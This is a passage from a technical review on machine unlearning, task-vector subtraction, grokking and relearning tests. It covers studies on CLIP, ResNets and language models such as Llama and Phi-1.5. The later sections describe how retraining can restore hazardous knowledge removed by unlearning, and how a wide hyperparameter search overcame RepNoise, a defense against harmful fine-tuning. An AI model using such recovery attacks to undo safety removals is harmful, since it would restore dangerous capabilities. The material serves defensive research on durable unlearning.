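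Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ran this test on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They used eight image classification tasks, including classifying car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. For each method, they looked for the multiple of τ that most reduced accuracy on the target task while preserving at least 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet, a large general image dataset used as the control.

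They compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning of the linearised model, in which the gradients stay fixed at their pretrained values. They also tried an intermediate version, which applied the task vector from ordinary fine-tuning to the linearised model. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on the target tasks for three versions of CLIP.

| Model | Before subtraction | Ordinary | Linearised afterwards | Linearised throughout |
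|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 7.9 |

Control accuracy differed by less than one point between the methods. Linearised fine-tuning's largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 13.1 points, for ViT-B/32. But linearising the model after ordinary fine-tuning gave 9.2 of those points, and for ViT-B/16 it did slightly better than linearised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came more from how the model responded to the edit than from the regime in which it had learned the task.

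This is partly because the output curves as the weights change. To second order, adding τ to the weights changes an output by a + b, where a is the linear effect and b comes from curvature. Subtracting τ changes it by −a + b. If a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, adding τ raises the score of the correct answer by 2, but subtracting it lowers the score by only 0.4. In a linearised model b = 0, so subtracting τ has exactly the opposite effect of adding it.

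Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way and applied the resulting weight changes to the linearised model. Accuracy on the individual tasks was much lower than in the full model, so the fine-tuning was not lazy. This conflicts with the evidence Simon and colleagues cite that fine-tuning is close to linear.

### Weight disentanglement

Subtraction must also leave other behaviour alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call a model weight disentangled if each task vector changes its outputs only on inputs from that vector's own task. In a linearised model, this means that for every input x from outside the task,

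τ·∇f(x; θ0) = 0

Linearised fine-tuning builds τ from the gradients of its training examples, so the condition requires the tangent kernel entries between x and those examples to be zero or to cancel out. This restricts the overlap between tasks but does not limit how many weights τ changes.

A behaviour can thus be spread over all the weights and still be subtracted cleanly. Suppose a model has four weights and τ = (½, ½, ½, ½), which is as diffuse as possible. If the gradient for a task input is (1, 1, 1, 1), adding τ raises that output by 2. If the gradient for a control input is (1, −1, 1, −1), the four contributions cancel. Subtracting all of τ therefore removes the behaviour and leaves the control output unchanged, whereas undoing the change to the first weight alone would lower both outputs by ½. The effect is localised to particular inputs, and an intervention has to act on the whole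 direction to make use of that.

Disentanglement appears to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, it reached an average accuracy of 48.5% on the individual tasks. After they added the eight task vectors, accuracy was 5.5%, almost the same as the untrained model's 5.3%. Linearised fine-tuning from random weights failed in the same way. Subtraction therefore seems to be cleanest when a model has features built during pretraining and responds linearly to later edits.

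A behaviour can be subtracted cleanly and still be relearned quickly. Subtraction doesn't change the tangent kernel of a linearised model, so under the residual equation relearning is harder only because it starts from a larger error. If fine-tuning fitted the task perfectly, subtracting the task vector τ once from the pretrained model doubles that model's error on the task. With a fixed kernel, this makes relearning only slightly longer.

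### The interference that remains

Linearised models are not perfectly disentangled. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, measure the remaining interference by how much a task vector changes the final features of inputs from other tasks. In a linearised model, the average squared change is proportional to

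τᵀGτ

The matrix G is the average of products of feature gradients over the other tasks' data. Once the researchers have calculated G, they no longer need the data. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which makes it far too large to store, so they approximate it with two much smaller matrices per layer. They add τᵀGτ as a penalty during fine-tuning.

In ViT-B/32, the penalty reduced target accuracy after subtraction from 9.3% to 3.4%, while control accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62.4%. In ViT-L/14, target accuracy fell from 7.5% to 3.5%. Less interference allows a larger subtraction before the control task suffers. The gain shows that the tasks still overlapped considerably with linearity alone.

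### Carrying the benefit into ordinary fine-tuning

Linearised models need about twice as much compute to run and often fit individual tasks less well, so researchers have tried to get similar task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) start from a condition close to the optimistic hypothesis. They prove that if two tasks rely on entirely separate internal features, a linearised model is disentangled with respect to them. The example with four weights shows that separate features are not necessary for disentanglement, and the researchers acknowledge that complete separation rarely occurs in practice.

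Their method instead adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each layer's weight update towards right angles with one another. This reduced the overlap between task vectors. In ViT-B/32, the penalty lowered target accuracy after subtraction from 25.05% to 18.55% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 11.47% to 11.39% with linearised fine-tuning. The improvement for ordinary fine-tuning was smaller in the other two models, at 0.78 and 1.76 points.

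Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, got closer to the linearised result. They trained an ordinary model and a linearised one together, and trained the ordinary model to reproduce the linearised model's final features. They also penalised interference in both models, calculating the penalty from a broad reference dataset. The finished model needs no more compute to run than any other, but training takes about three times as long and uses twice the memory.

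In ViT-B/32, this method reduced target accuracy after subtraction from 20.4% to 9.6%, close to the 9.3% from plain linearised fine-tuning. Linearised models with a penalty on interference did much better, at about 3%. In ViT-L/14, target accuracy was 11.7% with this method and 7.1% with plain linearised fine-tuning.

Sommariva and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately when adding task vectors. Imitating the linearised model was more effective at making the ordinary model respond linearly to changes in its weights. The penalty on interference was more effective at confining each vector's effect to its own task, and it also came closer to the full method's accuracy when used alone. This suggests that reducing interference matters more than linearity, although the researchers did not repeat the comparison for subtracting task vectors.

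In these experiments, restricting the update to a few weights made a task less removable than linearised fine-tuning did, which can change every weight. TaLoS, which changes only a sparse set of weights that other tasks are insensitive to, reached 18.4% in the ViT-B/32 comparison by Sommariva and colleagues. Porrello and colleagues quote a better figure of 11.0% from the original TaLoS paper, but that is still worse than the 9.3% of linearised fine-tuning.

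### Network width and unlearning

Width also affects methods that unlearn particular training examples. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the width of three image classifiers from 1% to 100% of the standard design. In most experiments they removed 200 training examples. They tested three unlearning methods. The first combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second, SCRUB, trains a copy of the network to diverge from the original only on the forget set. The third pushes weights towards zero without using the forget set. They retuned every method for each width because settings chosen for a standard network could put narrow ones at a disadvantage.

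The researchers distinguished two goals. For privacy, the network should make about as many errors on the forgotten examples as on new examples of the same classes. For removing a bias, it should stop predicting the labels in the forget set altogether. Wider networks generally gave the best balance between either goal and test accuracy, except that the method that ignores the forget set failed to remove biases from wide networks because those networks had memorised the examples.

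Alon and Dar compared each network's predictions before and after unlearning on 300 flat slices through the space of possible images. Wide networks were better at changing predictions near the forgotten examples while keeping them the same elsewhere. As with task vectors, successful removal was associated with prediction changes that were local in input space. The researchers did not examine whether the changes to the weights were also local.

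These results are weak evidence about laziness. The narrowest networks could not fit their training data, so width changed how much the networks could memorise as well as how they learned. The widest ResNet-18 had the standard 64 to 512 channels per layer, whereas Graldi and colleagues tested widths up to 4,096. Alon and Dar did not measure how far the features or the tangent kernel moved.

### Overcoming a simple rule

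Freezing a network's features tests directly whether a behaviour can change without new representations. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, a study of how people and networks learn exceptions. They use "unlearning" to mean overcoming an overly simple rule, not removing the influence of a forget set.

The task was to sort eight cartoon insects, described by three two-valued features, into good and bad. A rule based on one feature classified six of them correctly, and the other two were exceptions. The networks had 32 hidden neurons and small initial weights, which put training in the rich regime. Networks usually learned the rule first and misclassified the exceptions. They learned the exceptions better when training began with only rule-following examples and gradually added exceptions than when exceptions made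 up a quarter of the examples throughout.

This advantage depended only partly on what the networks had seen last. When the researchers gave every network the same extra block of mixed examples at the end of training, the curriculum's benefit on exceptions fell from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the networks first learned to sort other insects, using either a rule based on one feature or an "exclusive or" rule based on two. Learning the one-feature rule compressed the hidden representations of the eight insects into about 1.1 effective dimensions, compared with 2.9 for the "exclusive or" rule. The curriculum then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points after the "exclusive or" rule. The 1,027 people who did the same tasks also benefited more from the curriculum after the one-feature rule.

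Rubruck and colleagues attribute this to weak gradients after compression. Once a network has learned to ignore a feature, the feature barely activates the hidden neurons, so new examples do little to restore its representation. The curriculum contains the same number of exceptions but concentrates them late in training, which helps to expand the representation again.

They then repeated the experiment with the hidden layer frozen at larger random weights, so that only the readout could learn. The curriculum improved accuracy on exceptions by 11.1 points after the one-feature rule and 11.3 points after the "exclusive or" rule. A network can therefore overcome a simple rule without changing its hidden layer if its existing features already distinguish the exceptions. But the size of the benefit no longer depended on the earlier task, which indicates that the earlier task had influenced it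 by changing the hidden layer. The larger benefit in frozen networks is harder to interpret, because the researchers also increased the initial weights.

### The studies compared

These studies measure how much of a behaviour is lost or overridden and, in most cases, what else gets worse. None reports a relearning test, so they do not show how quickly the behaviour would return.

| Study | How the researchers set the regime | Outcome measured | Direction of the effect |
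|---|---|---|---|
| Graldi and colleagues | Output scale γ0; width under two scaling rules | Relative loss of accuracy on old tasks | Richer networks forget more, except when tasks are very similar |
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | Ordinary or linearised fine-tuning | Target accuracy after subtraction, with control accuracy preserved | Linearised models lose more of the target task |
| Porrello and colleagues | Linearised fine-tuning with a penalty on interference | Same | The penalty increases the loss further |
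| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary or linearised fine-tuning with updates at right angles | Same | Larger loss after ordinary fine-tuning; little change in most linearised models |
| Sommariva and colleagues | Ordinary fine-tuning that imitates a linearised model | Same | Larger loss than ordinary fine-tuning, smaller than the best linearised methods |
| Alon and Dar | Width only, with no measure of laziness | Errors on forgotten and test examples | Wider networks unlearn with less damage |
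| Rubruck and colleagues | Small initial weights, or frozen features | Accuracy on exceptions to a rule | The curriculum helps in both; the earlier task matters only when features can change |

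## Unlearning the same network before and after grokking

Liang and Li ran the same unlearning methods on image classifiers before and after grokking. Their study is the most direct published test of whether grokking makes training data easier to remove.

### Two checkpoints and five methods

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 and a smaller convolutional network (CNN) with 1.2 million weights, and saved two checkpoints of each. They saved the early checkpoint when developers would conventionally stop training, before the network began to overfit, and the grokked checkpoint after the delayed rise in test accuracy, typically around step 500,000.

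The forget set was 15% or 50% of the images in two classes (1,500 or 5,000 images). The retain set was everything else, including the other images of those two classes. They ran five unlearning methods three times each, with the same settings at both checkpoints: gradient ascent, SCRUB, fine-tuning on the retain set alone, ∇τ and Fisher forgetting. ∇τ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most for the forget set. The table gives the ResNet's average accuracy (%) when the forget set was 15% of the two classes.

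| Method | Forget set: early | Forget set: grokked | Retain set: early | Retain set: grokked | Test: early | Test: grokked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 86.3 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.6 | 70.9 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| ∇τ | 57.3 | 47.1 | 61.9 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.6 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 99.4 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
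| SCRUB | 85.4 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 89.7 | 73.1 | 81.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 90.1 | 30.4 | 87.9 | 32.2 | 70.7 |

With every method, the grokked network ended with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on everything else. Its results also varied less between runs. Under gradient ascent, the standard deviation of forget-set accuracy was 1.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the early network.

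The grokked network's advantage on the retain set comes partly from its higher starting point. Gradient ascent lowered its retain accuracy by 19 points, compared with only four for the early network. Test accuracy is better evidence of low collateral damage, since it fell by 0.3 points in the grokked network and four in the early one. Fine-tuning on the retain set should not lower accuracy on that set, yet the early network dropped from 79% to 30%, so the shared settings probably did not suit it. Alon and Dar retuned each method for each network to avoid this problem.

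The advantage was less consistent when the forget set was half of the two classes. SCRUB still left the ResNet with lower forget-set accuracy after grokking than before it (79.5% against 87.1%), but gradient ascent and ∇τ gave nearly equal figures at the two checkpoints.

### The right accuracy on forgotten images

Liang and Li treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, but whether it is depends on the aim. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two aims that researchers usually call by one name. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, so a perfectly untrained network matches one retrained without them. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, for which the reference is a network that never trained on any instance of it.

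Suppose the forget set contains 750 of 5,000 cat photographs. A network retrained on the other 4,250 would still recognise most of the 750, and a network that has correctly unlearned the 750 should too. Removing the concept of a cat would make the network fail on all 750. Liang and Li's experiments fit only the aim of forgetting particular photographs, because the other 4,250 are in the retain set, where they want accuracy to stay high.

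How much untraining an example needs depends on how far the network has memorised it. Triantafillou and colleagues use an existing memorisation score, which is the probability that the network predicts the example's given label when the example is in the training data, minus the probability when it is left out. A cat photograph mislabelled as a chair has a high score, since no network would predict "chair" without training on that photograph. A typical cat photograph scores near zero, and untraining it should change almost nothing.

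An appendix to Liang and Li's paper reports the retrained baseline needed to judge unlearning on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A ResNet retrained without the forget set still classified 84% of the forget-set images correctly. Gradient ascent lowered the grokked network's accuracy on those images from 100% to 6.4%, and the early network's to 11.8%. Untraining aims to match the retrained network, and both networks ended more than 70 points below it, with the early network slightly closer. The baseline is imperfect because the retrained network reached only 87% accuracy on its own training data, so it did not fit its data as well as the grokked network did.

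For CIFAR-10, test accuracy is a rough target for accuracy on the forgotten images. The grokked ResNet classified 81% of test images correctly, and Fisher forgetting and SCRUB brought its accuracy on forgotten images to about 80% without lowering test accuracy. That is close to ideal untraining if the two chosen classes are about as hard as the others. The early network had less to remove, since its accuracy on the retain set was less than six points above its test accuracy, compared with 19 points for the grokked network. Its small changes under the same two methods may therefore be nearly correct, although they look like failures if lower accuracy on forgotten images is always considered better.

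Membership inference attacks are a better test of untraining. In these attacks, someone tries to tell from a network's outputs whether an image was in its training data, and a success rate of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Liang and Li ran the attacks on the ResNet after three of the unlearning methods, for both sizes of forget set. The grokked network was closer to 0.5 in all six comparisons. The difference was large for SCRUB with half of the two classes removed (0.677 against 0.842) but small for gradient ascent with 15% removed (0.556 against 0.571). Together with the SCRUB and Fisher figures, these results are the study's best evidence that the grokked network is easier to untrain.

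### Forgetting through general damage

The clearest figures for unlearning speed come from the CNN. Using ∇τ to forget 15% of the images in the two classes took five to eight steps on the grokked CNN and 15 to 20 on the early one. At 50%, the numbers of steps were similar.

The same steps also removed most of the CNN's other abilities. Forget-set accuracy ended at 2.3% for the grokked CNN and 8.7% for the early one, but test accuracy also fell, from 65% to 29% for the grokked CNN and from 52% to 24% for the early one. Completely losing only the two target classes would have left the grokked CNN's test accuracy at about 52%, if all classes were equally hard, so the unlearning must have damaged the other eight classes as well. Gradient ascent left test accuracy at 17% for the grokked CNN and 12% for the early one, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The difference in steps shows that the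 grokked CNN was quicker to suppress, but it is little evidence of how selective the removal was.

### Gradient overlap and the module model

Liang and Li attribute the advantage to a smaller overlap between forget and retain data. The cosine they measured between the loss gradients of the two sets was 0.999 in the early ResNet and 0.426 in the grokked one. In the CNN, it fell from 0.990 to 0.521. In the earlier example with one forget gradient and one retain gradient, the shortest step that protects the retain output would be about 22 times as long as a plain step at a cosine of 0.999, but only 1.1 times as long at 0.426. A drop of this size could therefore make selective unlearning much easier.

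They explain the drop with a model of a network as a set of equal-sized modules. Each example activates each module independently with probability p. Gradients in different modules are at right angles, and two examples that activate the same module have gradients there with correlation ρ. Two examples share a given module with probability p², while the squared length of each gradient is proportional to p. The expected correlation between their gradients is therefore

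p²ρ/p = pρ

Liang and Li take 0.45 as typical of grokked networks and assume, without measuring it, that ρ is about 0.9. This gives an estimate of p = 0.5, meaning that each example uses half of the modules. But ρ = 0.45 and p = 1 would also give 0.45, and those values describe a single undivided network whose gradients are less alike.

The model also doesn't carry over from pairs of examples to whole datasets, although Liang and Li assume it does. Averaging gradients cancels what is particular to each example and keeps what they share. Under the model's assumptions, with pρ = 0.45, the cosine between the average gradients of two sets of 100 examples would be about 0.99. The cosine between large forget and retain sets can be low only if their examples tend to activate different modules, which the model rules out by giving every example the same probabilities.

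That separation could come from differences between classes, since the forget set came from only two of the ten. In an appendix, Liang and Li instead drew the forget set at random from all ten classes, and the advantage shrank. After gradient ascent at 15%, accuracy on the forget set was 61.4% in the grokked network and 63.0% in the early one. The grokked network's accuracy on the retain set was 67.4%, only six percentage points higher than on the forget set.

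A second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares patterns of internal activity. Its value for forget and retain images fell from 0.459 in the early network to 0.129 in the grokked one, which Liang and Li interpret as more separate representations. The measure usually compares two networks' responses to the same inputs. Here the inputs differ, so the result depends on which images are paired. The gradient evidence has a further weakness, because the appendix lists the same cosines, 0.999 and 0.426, for the ResNet on SVHN. Two datasets are unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so one pair may be a copying error.

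### Differences in fit and training length

The two checkpoints differ in much more than grokking. The early ResNet had not memorised its training data, since it classified only 79% of the retain set correctly. The grokked network had trained five to six times as long and classified every training image correctly. The comparison is therefore between an underfitted network and a fully fitted one, whereas the usual account of grokking involves a memorising network and a generalising one with equal training accuracy.

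How well a network fits its data can change the cosine even if the features stay the same. A loss gradient weights each example's output gradient by the remaining error, and in an underfitted network both sets still have large errors. In a network that fits its data exactly, loss gradients vanish. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) identifies this as a problem for existing unlearning methods. Measuring output gradients, and so the tangent kernel, would separate the effect of fit from the effect of changed features. It would also test whether the regime had changed, since grokking alone does not establish that.

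The grokked CNN may have forgotten faster because its weights were smaller. Long training with weight decay can shrink a network's weights, and the same learning rate then changes them by a larger proportion. A closer fit does not easily explain the faster forgetting, because it makes the loss gradients small, which should slow gradient ascent at first.

Liang and Li applied gradient ascent to the ResNet at many points in training. Before grokking, accuracy on the forget set rose with training and stayed close to accuracy on the retain set. After grokking, forget-set accuracy dropped well below retain-set accuracy. A steady effect of training length would not produce this reversal.

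The SVHN experiments also included spline-based networks, which divide the input space into regions and apply a linear rule in each. These networks matched the grokked one in training accuracy (100%) and test accuracy (about 93%). After gradient ascent at 15%, they kept only 14% test accuracy and still classified 16% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 48% and 6% for the grokked network. Their gradient cosine was 0.815. Good fit and accuracy are therefore not enough to produce the advantage, although a different kind of network is a weaker control than the same network trained differently.

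A third comparison used sharpness-aware minimisation to test whether a flatter loss around the weights explains the advantage. With gradient ascent on SVHN at 15%, sharpness-aware training produced much of the gain. Accuracy on the forget set was 11.8% for the early network, 8.7% with sharpness-aware training and 6.4% after grokking. Accuracy on retained and test images was between 25% and 29% for the early network, between 41% and 47% with sharpness-aware training, and about 48% after grokking. With ∇τ, sharpness-aware training lowered accuracy on the forget set, but accuracy on retained and test images was also lower than for the early network. Flatness therefore explains some of the advantage with gradient ascent, but not with ∇τ.

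Grokking itself may not have to reorganise a network. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that answer questions by combining two facts, and found that grokked and non-grokked models used identical inference paths for questions like those in training. Training history can also affect removal without any grokking. Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-weight Llama model three kinds of response to unsafe requests, in six orders, then made it unlearn one wording of a compliant answer. The order affected whether another compliant wording also became less likely.

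### Text examples learned early

Liang and Li could not make a language model grok as a whole, so they compared examples within one model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which has about 1.3 billion weights, for 100 epochs on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They called an example "locally grokked" if its loss fell by less than 0.01 after epoch 20, and "ungrokked" if it fell by more than 0.5. They then made the model unlearn 50 to 200 examples of one kind or the other.

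Extraction strength is higher when the model reproduces more of an answer. With 50 examples, it started at 0.597 on the forget set, and gradient ascent lowered it to 0.344 for locally grokked examples and 0.518 for ungrokked ones. On the retain set, it fell from 0.649 to 0.605 with locally grokked examples and 0.556 with ungrokked ones. Across six methods and four sizes of forget set, locally grokked examples were always forgotten more than ungrokked ones, and retention was equal or better. With representation misdirection, the difference in forgetting was never more than 0.026.

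The label is misleading because grokking means delayed generalisation, and these are the examples the model learned soonest. They may be easier to learn. Liang and Li reply that the answers in these examples were longer on average (157 characters against 150) and that final losses did not differ significantly between the groups. But a long answer can be predictable, and equal final losses do not show that two examples were equally hard to learn.

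Some examples are harder to unlearn than others, even in studies that don't select them by grokking. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the number of updates needed to unlearn an example varied with its difficulty score. Cheng and Agarwal (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, traced easy examples to shorter pathways in the early and middle parts of a model, and hard ones to longer pathways nearer the output. The Phi-1.5 results fit that pattern at least as well as they fit an effect of training regime.

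### The missing relearning test

Liang and Li did not retrain any unlearned network on the forgotten data, in the main experiments or the appendices. Their closest test of robustness altered the input images, not the weights. The study therefore provides evidence that suppression is easier and, in the ResNet, causes less collateral damage, but not about how quickly a network would relearn the forgotten images.

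Linear theory suggests that the answer could depend on the kind of later training. In the two-gradient example, training on the retain example would reverse nearly all of a plain unlearning step when the cosine is 0.999 but only 18% when it is 0.426, so forgetting should survive such training better in the grokked network. But relearning from the forgotten images could be faster in the grokked network, because its features suit the task better. The control for each checkpoint would be a network retrained without the forget set for the same length of time.

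No replication appears to have been published by December 2026, nor any study that sets the training regime, measures where a behaviour is stored, removes it and then retrains the network. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) comes closest. It compares the features of unlearned and retrained networks before further training, but across unlearning methods rather than training regimes.

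Two networks with identical outputs can provably diverge after one training step on the readout. For this step, the kernel entry for two images is the inner product of their features. If the entry is 0.8 in the unlearned network and 0.2 in the retrained one, training on one image moves the unlearned network's output on the other four times as far.

They also constructed a case in which untraining requires a network to learn something new. One feature predicts the correct labels in the retain set but the opposite labels in the forget set, so the two effects cancel. A network trained on all the data ignores this feature and relies on a shortcut. Once the forget set is deleted, however small it is, the effects no longer cancel, and a retrained network learns the feature that the original ignored. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance of features, but it can take almost as long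 as retraining.

In image classifiers, Dolgova and colleagues found that networks with a larger feature mismatch on the forget set differed more from the retrained network after partial relearning. They also measured how many of the retrained network's features were missing from the other networks on photographs of flowers. All eight unlearning methods left a larger mismatch than the network had before unlearning, although the difference was negligible for one method. A new readout trained to identify the flowers reached 90.3% accuracy with the retrained network's features and 75.5% with those from the method with the largest mismatch.

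## Relearning tests on unlearned networks

The studies that compare training regimes do not include relearning tests. Researchers have run many of these tests on language models and image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, but they usually keep the original training fixed and vary the unlearning method or the retraining data. Their results give direct evidence about what makes forgetting last, but only indirect evidence about whether the original training regime matters.

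### Building a sound test

The simplest test is to retrain a network on the forget set and count the steps until performance returns. However, retraining on the answers teaches them again, whether or not any information survived the unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts to be forgotten into two groups, T and V. They made a model unlearn both groups, retrained it on T alone, and measured its accuracy on V. If the facts in T don't help the model guess those in V, high accuracy on V must come from information still in the weights.

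The method depends on the facts being independent. One dataset paired invented names with random birth years, so nobody could infer one birth year from the others. As a control, they took a model that had never seen any of these birth years and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a network that had completely lost the fact should end up with weights that give no clue to the change. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y should be zero:

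I(U(θ); Y) = 0

High accuracy on V shows that this condition fails, but low accuracy does not show that it holds, because a stronger attack might succeed. For example, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not recover any of the facts in V.

A weak relearning attack can make a suppressed behaviour look as if it has been removed. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best result, and Lee and colleagues likewise judged each network by the most successful of several learning rates. Deeb and Roger also found that a wide enough search over training settings overcame RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult.

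Comparisons between retraining datasets need equal numbers of training steps too. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, trained for a fixed number of passes through each dataset, so larger datasets produced more updates. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave every dataset the same number of steps. Because recovery can peak in the middle of retraining and then decline, the paper reported the highest recovery at any step. BLUR had concluded that text on the forgotten topic revived knowledge best, but most of that advantage disappeared under this procedure.

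### Recovery without the answers

Deeb and Roger measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Retraining both models helps avoid mistaking gains from practice with the question format for recovered knowledge. They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The methods were gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, training on wrong answers, and representation misdirection (RMU), which perturbs the model's internal activity on the forget set.

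Among models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, the recovery rate exceeded 88% for facts learned in pretraining, but two of the three methods gave much lower recovery for facts learned in fine-tuning. Stronger unlearning did little to reduce recovery. On questions about the dates of historical events, models still had high accuracy on V after retraining, even when RMU was strong enough to cut retain accuracy to 25%.

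They also checked that the test could detect information known to still be in the model. They taught a model random birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while freezing the first half. The layers that had learned the birthdays therefore did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

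In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether retraining on loosely related data could restore unlearned knowledge. They made one model unlearn facts about invented authors, then retrained it on questions that left out one book by each author. The model again produced titles missing from the retraining data. Another model, which had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, could name Hermione Granger again after retraining on excerpts without any sentence that mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger". The researchers checked that the missing names could not be inferred from the retraining text alone.

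In both experiments, recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. In the experiment with authors, success declined when retraining continued past 40 steps. Hu and colleagues also recovered hazardous answers by retraining on general public information that did not contain them. They attribute these results to correlations in the original data, which make associated items more likely to return when one item is restored.

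### The similarity that matters

Yoon and colleagues separated the effect of shared topic from that of shared sentence form. Their model had learned about invented authors and then unlearned ten of them, and the test questions asked for those ten authors' full names. The first retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors.

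After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the names, even though its questions contained them. Retraining on the second set restored them within a few updates, although none of the forgotten authors appeared in it. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45 against 0.23), measured by the character edits needed to turn one text into another.

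The tangent kernel may explain this, because Yoon and colleagues found that questions in the same form produced gradients closely aligned with those of the test questions. When they rewrote the forget set in varied sentence forms before unlearning, the model forgot faster and recovered less. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent did, but retraining on questions of the same form could restore them completely, so easy suppression did not guarantee durable forgetting.

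Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that unlearning often adds a single inhibitor that blocks all the forgotten material, so any retraining that disables the inhibitor would restore everything at once. They reproduced this effect in a classifier with 144 fixed features on a two-dimensional grid, where training changed only how the classifier combined the features. After it had unlearned two groups of points, A and B, its accuracy on each was 2% or less. Relearning B alone raised accuracy on A to 93%.

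To limit this recovery, the researchers unlearned in stages. They first made the classifier unlearn A while retaining B, which forced it to build a block specific to A, and then made it unlearn both. Relearning B then raised accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Recovery also shrank when the researchers placed the groups in separate areas of the grid, where the groups shared fewer features.

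In a seven-billion-parameter language model, adding stages to RMU created a similar one-way barrier. Retraining on ordinary text weakened the barrier more than retraining on multiple-choice questions did, so its strength depended partly on the form of the attack, as expected from the results on sentence form.

### Retraining on retained images

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train the ideal control, a network trained from scratch without the forget set. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used this control on CIFAR-10. Its forget set was 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes, because the control would have classified typical ones correctly anyway.

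After unlearning with SCRUB or several other methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs was around 50%, close to the control's. The researchers then trained each network on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed near 50% in the control. Retraining on new images from the same distribution had a weaker effect, so part of the recovery depended on reusing the original training data.

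In the two-gradient example from the linear theory, training on retained data partly reverses unlearning in the same way. A partial reversal can restore accuracy, because an image classifier predicts the original label again once that label becomes the most likely one.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict resistance to relearning. Methods that moved the weights only slightly were the most vulnerable. They also measured accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of weights. For vulnerable methods such as SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the whole line, whereas it fell partway along the line from the original weights to the control.

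They then designed methods to increase the distance. One added random noise to every weight before training on the retain set, and another rewarded moving away from the original weights. Networks produced by both methods resisted retraining much better than those produced by earlier methods, but the most resistant networks had the lowest test accuracy. A third method created a large barrier on the line between the networks without moving the weights very far. It was less effective, so distance predicted resistance better than the barrier did.

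### Which weights move

Distance can be misleading because random damage also moves weights a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared it with a measure of where the changes fall. They call a weight forget-critical if it is large and its input is more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For a weight W with average input activity x_f on the forget set and x_r on the retain set, the importance score is approximately

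|W| · x_f / x_r

Swapping x_f and x_r gives the score for retained material. The predictor is high when the largest changes are to forget-critical weights and not to retain-critical ones.

Across 30 unlearned language models that still worked properly, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the new predictor, where −1 would mean perfect prediction of resistance. The researchers had also built an unlearning method on the same principle, and including its models could have favoured their predictor. Without those models, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

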